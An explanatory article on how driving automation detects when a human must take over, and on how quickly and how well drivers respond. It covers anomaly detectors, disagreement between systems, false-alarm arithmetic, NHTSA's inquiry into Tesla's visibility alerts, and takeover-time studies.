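*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes a detector that checks the image instead of the steering. Pomerleau gave ALVINN 960 additional output units, one for each point in the image, and trained the network to reproduce its input on them while it learned to steer. All the information has to pass through a few hidden units, which cannot store 960 separate values, so they learn to represent what the training images have in common, such as the positions of the road edges. The network can then reproduce a familiar road fairly accurately but makes mistakes on an unfamiliar one. When a network trained only on unbroken lines received an image of a line with a gap, it filled in the gap.

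To compare the image I with the copy R, the program calculates their correlation:

ρ = (mean of I·R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

Here I·R is the product of the two brightness values at each point, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much brightness varies across an image. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Suppose a row of four points has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, where the 1 is a white line. A copy with the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 is paler but has the line in the right place, so ρ is 1 and the error is 0. A copy with the values 0, 1, 0, 0 has the line one point too far left, so ρ is −0.33 and the error is 1.33. Pomerleau chose this measure because the copy's overall brightness and contrast sometimes differed from the original's even on familiar roads.

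Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, which the network had not encountered in training. The reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. For the same network, the mismatch in the shape of the output had a correlation of 0.90. He had also tried to recover the image without extra output units, by running the hidden units' activation backwards through the existing weights, but the correlation was only 0.76 on the same kind of test.

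Much of the 0.92 could come from the change of road, which raised both errors at once. The test is good evidence that the method detects a new type of road, but weaker evidence that it can pick out the few bad steering commands on a road the network was trained on.

ALVINN slowed down when its error in reconstructing the input image was high. It also used this reconstruction error to choose between networks. A network trained on one-lane roads and another trained on two-lane roads both processed every image, and the van followed the one with the lower error. In this way it drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph. If every network had a high error, none suited the road, and a person had to drive or train a new network.

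Input reconstruction is an anomaly detector, a method that measures how unusual an input is. Unusual inputs are not always dangerous. In one of Pomerleau's tests of the backwards method, the error rose on a bend sharper than most in the training set, but the network steered through it correctly. An ordinary-looking scene can also be dangerous, for example when a car ahead is about to brake.

Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training roads. A network with billions of weights, trained on millions of varied scenes, could probably reconstruct an unfamiliar road quite well, so an accurate reconstruction would be weaker evidence of good steering. Another kind of anomaly detector raises an alarm when the network's activations are too far from all those that the training images produced. Both methods measure how unfamiliar a scene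 is rather than how dangerous it is.

### Two systems that disagree

Carmakers rarely let outsiders see how their software works, so Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tested a method that needs only the software's steering angle. They compared Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with an end-to-end network of their own. Their network computed a steering angle from three difference images, each showing what had changed over a third of a second, which together covered the last second of video. They trained it on data from 420 hours of driving in which Autopilot controlled 16 Teslas.

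The program limits the two systems' steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, then divides them by 10 so that each lies between −1 and 1. It adds up the differences between the two angles over the 30 video frames in one second and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees (30 × 0.33 ≈ 10).

Fridman and colleagues tested this on 6,500 disengagements, some by the driver and some by Autopilot. They took equal numbers of one-second windows from around disengagements and from the rest of the driving, and the alarm was right for 90.4 per cent of them. The abstract describes this figure as the share of difficult disengagements that the method predicted, but the paper calculates it from the average error on both kinds of window. The team also installed the system in a Tesla, where it updated a warning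 screen within 200 milliseconds. During a rush-hour drive it seemed to give useful warnings several times, though the paper doesn't count the false ones.

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that both systems make. The second network had learned from Autopilot's own steering, so it could easily have copied some of Autopilot's faults. In an experiment with photographs in the same paper, two networks named the main object in each picture. If a person had corrected every answer on which they differed, the first network's error rate would have fallen from 25.2 to 10.7 per cent. Both networks gave the same wrong answer in the remaining cases, which made up more than two fifths of the first network's original errors.

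Even so, disagreement between the two networks was a good guide to which pictures a person should check. If the person had checked the same number of pictures at random, the error rate would have fallen only to 19.3 per cent. Averaging the networks' answers without human help reduced it only to 24.4 per cent.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble extends the comparison to several networks that differ, for example, in their random starting weights. Suppose five networks process an image of a familiar road and output curvatures of 0.0019, 0.0020, 0.0020, 0.0020 and 0.0021. On a snow-covered road, they output −0.004, 0, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.009. The average is 0.002 in both cases, so a car that followed the average would steer the same way on both roads. But the standard deviation is about 0.00006 on the familiar road and 0.0042 on the snow, nearly 70 times as large. The program can raise an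 alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Dropout produces a similar spread of answers from a single network by switching off randomly chosen units. Engineers normally use it only in training, as Fridman and colleagues did, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few units. To estimate uncertainty, a program leaves dropout on while the car is driving, processes the same image several times with different units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. This avoids training and storing extra networks but still requires repeated calculations.

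A small spread in the networks' predictions means only that they learned the same answer, which may be wrong. At a motorway exit where half the drivers stay and half leave, five networks trained to minimise squared error would predict almost the same path, the average of the two, which leads into the gore area between the motorway and the exit. More training data would bring their predictions even closer together.

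A network that outputs several paths with probabilities can show this kind of ambiguity, but ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask the driver to take over. Before an exit, equal probabilities for staying and leaving are normal, and the navigation system can choose between them. The system needs the driver's help if it has no route or if none of its paths is safe.

### Predicting the takeover itself

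Another approach is to train a model on past takeovers so that it learns what usually comes before them. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of this approach, built from everyday drives with comma.ai devices. It contains 162 hours of driving by 150 people, including 1,793 takeovers. Nearly all the changes of control were between the driver and openpilot's steering combined with the car's own adaptive cruise control. A model has to predict from five seconds of data whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. The data can include video of the road and the driver, the car's motion, and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead.

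A model can appear to predict a takeover when it has only detected that one has begun. Drivers usually take over by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel, and these actions appear in the car's data shortly before the automation switches off. The researchers therefore created a second version of the test that leaves out data on the pedals and the driver's force on the steering wheel. The remaining data end at least one second before the driver acts.

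The same type of model, which combines many decision trees, produced very different results in the two versions:

| Version | Score | Score for random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pedal and steering actions visible | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| Driver's actions hidden | 0.056 | 0.035 |

The score is roughly the share of alarms that are followed by a takeover, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A perfect model would score 1. The model was barely better than chance when the driver's actions were hidden from it. The best model in the study scored 0.514 and 0.070, and extending the observation period to 30 or 60 seconds did not help.

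Wang and colleagues also measured how well the models performed with one false alarm allowed per hour. The best model detected 28 per cent of takeovers when it had access to the driver's actions and at most 2 per cent when it did not. With access, the earliest warning typically came three seconds before the takeover, the maximum the test allowed. A system could use this signal to make the change of control smoother, but a driver who is already braking doesn't need an alarm.

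openpilot's driving model already predicts the probability of its own disengagement. On the few drives for which these predictions were available, it scored 0.293, compared with 0.122 for random guessing. The decision-tree model scored 0.771 on the same data, but it had access to the driver's pedals and steering, while openpilot's network works mainly from camera images.

These results do not prove that steering failures are unpredictable, because drivers started more than 92 per cent of the takeovers, and some of them probably wanted to stop for petrol or take a different road. A camera pointed at the road cannot show such plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that better data on the driver, such as gaze or physiological measurements, might help. Such data could improve predictions of what the driver will do, but they would not reveal a failure that the driver has not noticed.

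The same leak may have inflated the 90.4 per cent figure in *Arguing Machines*. Each window ran from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it, and the program read the steering angle from the car, so some of the "disagreement" could have been the driver already turning the wheel.

### What a map can announce

Sometimes the need for a driver depends on where the car is, so a map can record it in advance. In ALVINN's map system, a person drew trigger lines across the road on the map before the drive and attached a message to each. When the van crossed a line, the program sent its message, such as an instruction to slow down, switch to the two-lane network or prepare for an intersection.

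This works only if the system can locate the van accurately. Pomerleau's system estimated the van's position from its motion, with an error of about 1 per cent of the distance travelled, so after a kilometre a message could come 10 metres too early or too late. The system corrected the estimate with a laser scanner that recognised landmarks such as trees and mailboxes. On one drive the van followed a half-mile route between two houses, passed parked cars and stopped within a metre of its destination.

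A map can give the driver a much earlier warning than any detector that relies on the current image. If a Level 3 system may operate only up to a certain point on the road, a warning issued 1 km before that point gives the driver 45 seconds' notice at 80 km/h. The designer can change that distance to provide whatever time drivers turn out to need.

But a map does not show roadworks that began after it was drawn. For such cases, Pomerleau proposed alarms that were not tied to a fixed position. If a vision program recognised a "road construction ahead" sign, the system would respond as if the van had crossed a trigger line. Detection would then depend on the camera again, but recognising a standard sign is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar road layout will cause steering errors.

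### Why most alarms are false

A detector's accuracy means little without the number of occasions on which it could be wrong. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 500 km, about as often as the best version of PilotNet did on highways. At 100 km/h, it covers this distance in five hours, or 18,000 seconds. A detector that checks once a second makes 18,000 checks, only one of which coincides with a real need. If it catches 99 per cent of real needs and wrongly raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks, the expected numbers are

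true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 17,999 × 0.01 ≈ 180

The driver hears an alarm every 100 seconds on average, and about one in 180 is real, so the driver has little reason to react quickly to the next one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.006 per cent for true and false alarms to be equally common.

Better steering increases the ratio of false alarms to true ones. If the car needs the driver to take over only once every 5,000 km, the same detector raises about 1,800 false alarms for every true one. A safer car therefore needs a much more accurate detector.

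Disengagements were far more common in *Arguing Machines* than in this example. If all 6,500 came from the 420 hours of driving, there was one about every four minutes. The detector was right 90.4 per cent of the time when half of the windows came from disengagements. If its 9.6 per cent error rate applied equally to both kinds of window, it would correctly flag about five seconds and wrongly flag about 22 between one disengagement and the next. About four fifths of the flagged seconds would therefore be false alarms.

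BATON's limit of one false alarm per hour is closer to what a driver might accept. But if a car needs help once every five hours, that limit still allows up to five false alarms for each real need, and the detector may also miss the real need.

The system can reduce false alarms by requiring several positive checks in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false results would be 0.01³, or one in a million. But errors tend to cluster, because the wet road or low sun that causes one is usually still there a second later. If a false result has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 180 false results form about 36 runs averaging five seconds, and 23 of these last three seconds or more. Requiring three positive checks in a row then reduces the false alarms from 180 to 23, but it delays every real alarm by two seconds, in which the car travels another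 56 metres.

The detector can also make a less precise prediction, such as whether the car will need help within the next minute. Five hours contain only 300 one-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window produces three false alarms per real need. However, a 1 per cent rate is harder to achieve over a minute than over a second, and the driver learns only that the problem lies somewhere in the next 1.7 km. An early, vague warning may still be more useful to an inattentive driver than a precise one that comes too late.

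A detector can make use of location, because failures are more likely at known places such as exits and junctions. Suppose these take up 2 per cent of the driving time but account for half of the real needs. A detector that runs only there makes 720 checks over 1,000 km, raises about seven false alarms and catches one real need. That ratio is much better than 180 to one, but the other half of the real needs get no warning. A better design would keep the detector on everywhere and make it more sensitive near exits and junctions.

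### Failures the system does not notice

The system can easily foresee the end of a permitted area because someone has recorded where it is. It cannot foresee the loss of a camera signal, but it can detect the loss at once. The hardest failures to detect are those in which every internal signal looks normal. In the Mountain View crash, an anomaly detector might have found nothing unusual in the gore area, which looked like a lane, and a second network could also have followed the area's painted lines.

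After some failures go unnoticed, engineers can add alarms to detect them in future. The Iowa team did this after its bus lost its satellite position on a curve without warning. Such alarms work for specific faults, such as a receiver restarting, but someone has to identify each fault first. A driver or an independent sensor still has to detect any other faults.

Poor visibility should be one of the easier cases to detect, because fog and glare affect a large part of the image, and fog often builds up before the car reaches anything it could hit. But an image that shows no other car can mean either that the road is empty or that the camera cannot see a car that is there, so the system has to detect the fog itself. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 80 metres away, an alarm that comes only when that car appears leaves the driver 2.9 seconds at 100 km/h. An alarm about the fog could come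 long before.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's FSD has a program to detect when the driver should take over, which the company calls degradation detection. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when the company began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency is investigating whether the program recognises poor visibility and alerts drivers in time. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

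The agency began investigating four crashes in October 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Besides the nine crashes, Tesla's answers revealed others in poor visibility in which the alert came late or not at all. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

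Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can show that the detector misses some dangerous conditions, but not what share it misses or how often it gives false alarms. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, so the count may be too low. Crash reports also leave out false alarms and the times an alert came early enough.

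NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, requires the company to provide much of the missing information, including which conditions the system recognises, which it cannot recognise, and when it disengages. For conditions that lead to a disengagement, Tesla must also state how long the system takes to recognise the problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Even if the system recognises a problem quickly, the driver may have too little time to take over if the alert comes late or the system disengages almost immediately afterwards.

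The request also covers monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which could help investigators calculate crash rates. It includes material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests that radar helped in some situations, but it does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

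The Chinese technology site 快科技, citing Electrek, reports in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that the investigation also covers a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can more easily miss a real one. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the request or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

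Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as continuing.

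## How drivers respond when control returns to them

How early an alarm has to come depends on how much the driver still has to do after it. A driver whose attention is elsewhere goes through six steps on the way back to steady manual driving:

1. noticing the alarm, or the hazard itself
2. looking at the road
3. understanding the situation, including where the other vehicles are and which way is clear
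4. moving hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals
5. braking or steering
6. stabilising the car in a lane at a suitable speed

The steps can overlap, and researchers usually stop timing at step 5. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. This input is typically a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. After a takeover time of three seconds, therefore, the driver has done something deliberate, but the car may still be heading for the obstacle. For this reason, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats stabilisation as a separate phase. It cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could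 do nothing else to prevent a collision.

### Five seconds' warning or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the system was flawless and gave them an on-screen task that kept their eyes off the road. After about 14 minutes, an alarm sounded as the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane. The alarm came when half of the participants were 5 seconds from the crash and the other half were 7 seconds away. Another group drove the same road manually, without an alarm. After exclusions, the comparison covered 28 drivers of the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

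| Time to impact at the alarm | First braking, automated car | First steering, automated car | Average peak acceleration, automated car | Average peak acceleration, manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 s | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and sideways acceleration. The drivers with the shorter warning came fairly close to the limit of about 8 m/s² at which tyres slide on dry asphalt.

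These drivers reacted at least a second sooner than those with seven seconds, but they generally drove worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder. Nobody hit anything in the middle lane because the researchers had left it empty, but on a real motorway a driver who changed lanes without looking could have hit a car in the blind spot.

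A fast takeover can be poor because the driver has skipped step 3. Braking is the natural choice for a driver who does not yet know whether the next lane is free, because it gives them time to check. But it also endangers the vehicle behind. A longer warning lets the driver look first, which makes the takeover slower but usually better.

Late manoeuvres also have to be harsher. If a car moves sideways by d metres in T seconds, and its sideways acceleration rises and falls smoothly as a sine wave, the peak acceleration is

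a = 2πd / T²

For a lane 3.7 metres wide, this gives 1.5 m/s² over four seconds and 5.8 m/s² over two, so halving the time quadruples the acceleration. The braking needed to stop also increases as time shortens, but less steeply. At 120 km/h, a driver who brakes 2.06 seconds into a five-second warning has 98 metres left and needs a steady 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. One who brakes 3.10 seconds into a seven-second warning has 130 metres left and needs 4.3 m/s².

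Lack of time only partly explains how drivers respond. Drivers with seven seconds' warning had slightly more time left when they acted than the manual drivers who saw the crash five seconds ahead, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. The manual drivers had their hands on the wheel and already knew the traffic around them. Gold and colleagues conclude that two extra seconds cannot fully make up for having been away from the driving. The five-second comparison included only five manual drivers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference in peak acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant.

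### From two seconds to 26

An obstacle ahead pressures drivers to take over quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers with no obstacle, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In their simulator, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 120 km/h, a car travels 63 metres in 1.9 seconds and 857 metres in 25.7 seconds.

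Drivers who had been reading took longer to respond than those who had been monitoring, and their times varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median delay was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on the task. A person who takes 25 seconds when nothing is urgent may be finishing a paragraph, so the long times do not show how quickly that person could respond in an emergency. They do show that if the system gave everyone the seven seconds common in emergency experiments, some drivers would still be reading when the time ran out, and others would rush, braking and swerving suddenly as Gold's group had observed. At a planned exit, where there is no emergency, the short deadline itself would create a danger.

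*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the most comprehensive set of figures, combining 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from those studies, one for each group and set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At the slow end, participants had a 60-second countdown and saw no reason to hurry.

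To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which keeps most other things equal:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | +0.49 s |
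| Watching or reading something with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

Holding a phone delays drivers far more than using a screen on the dashboard, probably because they have to put the phone down before taking the wheel. Gold's group found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and a screen in the console, but with 28 drivers they could easily have missed one. Age had no consistent effect.

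Practice is last in the table, but it matters more on real roads than that position suggests. In an experiment, drivers take over for the second time minutes after the first. The owner of a reliable car may go months without an urgent request, so the slower first response is the better guide to how that owner will respond.

The average of 2.72 seconds also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and a tenth takes 9, their average is 2.7 seconds, yet a five-second warning would run out before the tenth driver began to act. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread between individuals grew with the average (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to produce more very slow drivers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and almost all of the evidence comes from simulators, where a late response has no consequences.

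Some production cars give drivers much less time than any of these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests from 2025 of two cars at the limits of their lane-keeping. When the cars left their lane, the takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand in one car and 0.47 seconds in the other. The first car was 0.2 metres from the edge of its lane when it issued the request. If it kept moving sideways at the same rate and the driver responded after 2.72 seconds, it would be nearly 0.8 metres outside its lane. Only a driver who was already watching the road, as Level 2 requires, could prevent that.

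### How much time to allow

A time budget is the time a driver has to deal with a problem after a takeover request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested the customary budget of seven seconds on 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove at 100 km/h towards a collision scene, and the participants had to take over and pass the scene on the left. Each did so nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

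Seven seconds was enough for drivers to avoid a crash in every condition, but it was comfortable only in the easier ones. With more traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The memory task had weaker effects and did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

The researchers then looked at what they call the takeover buffer:

buffer = time budget − takeover time

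Drivers always had a budget of seven seconds, so a driver who acted after two seconds had a buffer of five seconds left. Performance was best with buffers of five to six seconds, which only drivers who reacted within two seconds could have. These drivers may have been better at driving or had easier scenarios, so the result does not prove that giving slow drivers more time would help them as much.

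Participants also stated how much time they would have liked. Their preferred budget rose with their takeover time t, roughly as 0.86t + 6.14 seconds, which gives 7.9 seconds for a driver who needs 2 seconds to take over and 10.4 for one who needs 5. From these preferences the team derived a rule for an adaptive budget. The system predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The average error relative to drivers' preferences is 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed budget of seven seconds. Because the added time drops abruptly above 3 seconds, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one with 3.1 gets only 8.4. A smooth formula would avoid this. No participant drove with an adaptive budget in the experiment.

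The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues describes an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs and then get worse as it grows further. A driver may mistake a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm and return to the phone. This is less of a concern at a planned exit, where the driver knows what the request is for, than on an open road with nothing in sight.

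The type of hazard may affect drivers' responses more than what they were doing beforehand. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, recruited 38 drivers for a simulator study. A voice asked them to take control either because a pedestrian had stepped into the road or because a crashed or stopped car blocked a lane. Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds from their first input to get clear of the pedestrian, and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the car. Holding a conversation or doing a memory exercise beforehand made no significant difference to these times.

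Part of the gap must come from the hazards themselves, because a driver has to wait for a pedestrian who walks across the road and then stops in it. The measure also starts with the driver's first input, so it leaves out any earlier delay, when a distraction would have its most direct effect. Still, the small effect of talking and remembering fits the meta-analysis, in which tasks that occupied the eyes or hands slowed drivers but purely mental tasks did not reliably do so. A system that estimates readiness only from the driver's state would not account for how hard the takeover is.

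### Takeovers on real roads

Experiments time a driver's response from an alarm, but Level 2 drivers often take over without one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from everyday driving in a public data set called ADAS-TO, which covers 364 drivers and 99 car models. Devices running software based on openpilot recorded the drives. Each 20-second clip is centered on the disengagement and combines video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedals and the car ahead. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and the carmaker's own system was driving in the rest.

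Most of the takeovers had little to do with danger. The researchers sorted the clips by what the car was doing:

| Situation | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes, merging or leaving the road | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

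Turns, stops and lane changes together account for three fifths of the total. In these cases, people switch lane-keeping off because they want to do something it was not built to do. The categories are approximate. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they agreed on 79 per cent.

For the rest of the analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers that they had confirmed by hand as lane-keeping or car-following. In 65.6 per cent of those where the driver braked or steered, the action began before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.2 metres. Pressing the brake normally switches the system off, so the two events almost coincide, and their order depends partly on how each car's software handles the pedal. The 65.6 per cent figure therefore doesn't show when the driver noticed the problem.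 ADAS-TO has no camera pointed at the driver, so it cannot show steps 1 to 3.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest TTC in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. The average TTC curve for all events in which the driver braked, including those outside the 2,031, reached its low point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This figure is not a typical reaction time.

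The margin keeps shrinking because braking takes effect gradually. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, TTC changes at the rate

−1 + s·b / c²

With no braking, b is 0 and the TTC falls by one second every second. It rises only when b exceeds c²/s. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so the TTC is 6 seconds. For the first second after the driver takes over, the closing speed stays the same, so the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the TTC to 5 seconds. Then the brakes reduce the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. After one more second, the gap is 21 metres and the closing speed is 3 metres per second, so the TTC has risen to 7 seconds, although the cars are still getting closer.

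The 78.5 per cent is therefore not alarming by itself, because any driver who takes over while closing on another car will pass through a lower TTC unless the car was already braking hard enough. Wang and Zhou also point out that they cannot tell from their data what would have happened if the system had stayed on. It might have braked a moment later, or not at all. The result does show that measurement should continue past the moment of disengagement. By the team's estimate, half of the closing conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter had not resolved within five seconds.

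How hard did people brake? The researchers fitted a formula to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

braking = 3.21 · v^0.74 · s^(−0.22) · (c / s)

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, and the formula uses the gap and closing speed from about a third of a second earlier. The last factor, c/s, is the inverse of TTC. The researchers call this factor looming, because a vehicle appears to grow faster when it is near or approaching quickly. At 90 km/h, with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the formula gives 2.7 m/s² for a gap of 30 metres and 1.2 m/s² for a gap of 60 metres. The researchers tested the formula on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it, and supplied the real motion of the car ahead. The predicted gap was typically wrong by 1.34 metres over five seconds.

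They then applied the formula to the seconds before takeovers, to compare the automated car with a human driver in the same position. If the car was closing in faster than the formula predicted for a human, the driver was more likely to take over. Each additional 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a disengagement within the next quarter-second by about 20 per cent. Plausibly, people take over when the car has not started braking at the point where they would have.

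This improves prediction only slightly over simpler data on speed and distance. The complete model flagged 48 per cent of the takeovers at a setting that also flagged 5 per cent of the comparison episodes, and it gave at least one second's notice for 29 per cent. These results look far better than the near-chance results on BATON, but the test covered only episodes in which the car was already closing on another vehicle, and it gives no false-alarm rate per hour of driving.

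The team also reviewed 749 takeovers with unusually small margins or violent manoeuvres. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40 per cent of these the TTC fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but was missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. The fault could be in a sensor, the tracking software or only the recording, since the carmakers' systems do not report which vehicle they were following. Another 82 of the 749 involved a vehicle cutting in, and 69 a place where lanes merged, split or shifted. These are the most extreme cases in the collection, so their shares cannot be used to estimate how often such situations occur in ordinary driving.

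### Do drivers keep watching?

All of this concerns people who did take over. Whether a Level 2 driver notices the problem depends on what the driver does during the long stretches when nothing goes wrong, and the studies seem to contradict each other about what drivers do then.

MIT has recorded drivers in their everyday cars for years. Wang and Zhou list the project at 122 participants and 511,000 miles. In 2019, Fridman and other researchers on the project examined thousands of moments when Tesla owners switched Autopilot off. They concluded that the owners remained functionally vigilant, meaning they noticed difficult situations and responded in time, even though they used Autopilot for about a third of their miles.

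The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab reached a gloomier conclusion. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement from driving as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

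A follow-up compared three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in all according to Malay Mail (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that all three groups were more distracted with the system on. The typical distractions were checking a phone or eating, according to IIHS. One group was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the beginning, so its behaviour did not get worse over the month. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) later published the comparison in a journal as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

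A companion study followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Many quickly learned the timing of Autopilot's attention reminders. On average, drivers responded to a reminder in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which kept the warning from escalating. The institute's president, David Harkey, said people had learned from the reminders that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". A nudge proves that a hand has reached the wheel (step 4), but not that the driver has looked at the road or understood what is on it.

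IIHS measured how much of the time drivers were doing something else, while Fridman's group measured whether they coped when something happened. A driver can be distracted for 30 per cent of a journey and still cope with nearly everything, by looking away on an empty straight and looking up before a junction. But this works only for problems that the driver can see coming. Suppose a car needs help once every 500 km at unpredictable moments, and the owner drives 15,000 km a year with the system on. The car will need help 30 times that year, and on about nine of those occasions the driver will be looking at or handling something else.

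The studies also differed in their drivers. The Tesla owners in the MIT study had chosen an early version of Autopilot and learned its weaknesses, and they had to step in often enough to be reminded of them. The IIHS volunteers were using an unfamiliar system in a borrowed car. Comparisons with manual driving can also mislead, because people switch automation on where the road is easy and might have reached for the phone there anyway. This is less likely to explain the rise in distraction over the month of the first Volvo study, when the same people were using the same system. Together, the studies make it likely that drivers watch the road less as they get used to a system that seldom surprises them, but they do not establish how many more failures those drivers miss.

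### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted this pattern in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator must still do the tasks the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest, and watch the automation in case it fails.

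Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over control. Their manual skills fade without practice, and they cannot pay attention for long to a process in which almost nothing happens. Operators who have not been controlling the process must also work out its current state from scratch when they take over, usually while it is behaving abnormally and demands more skill than usual. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

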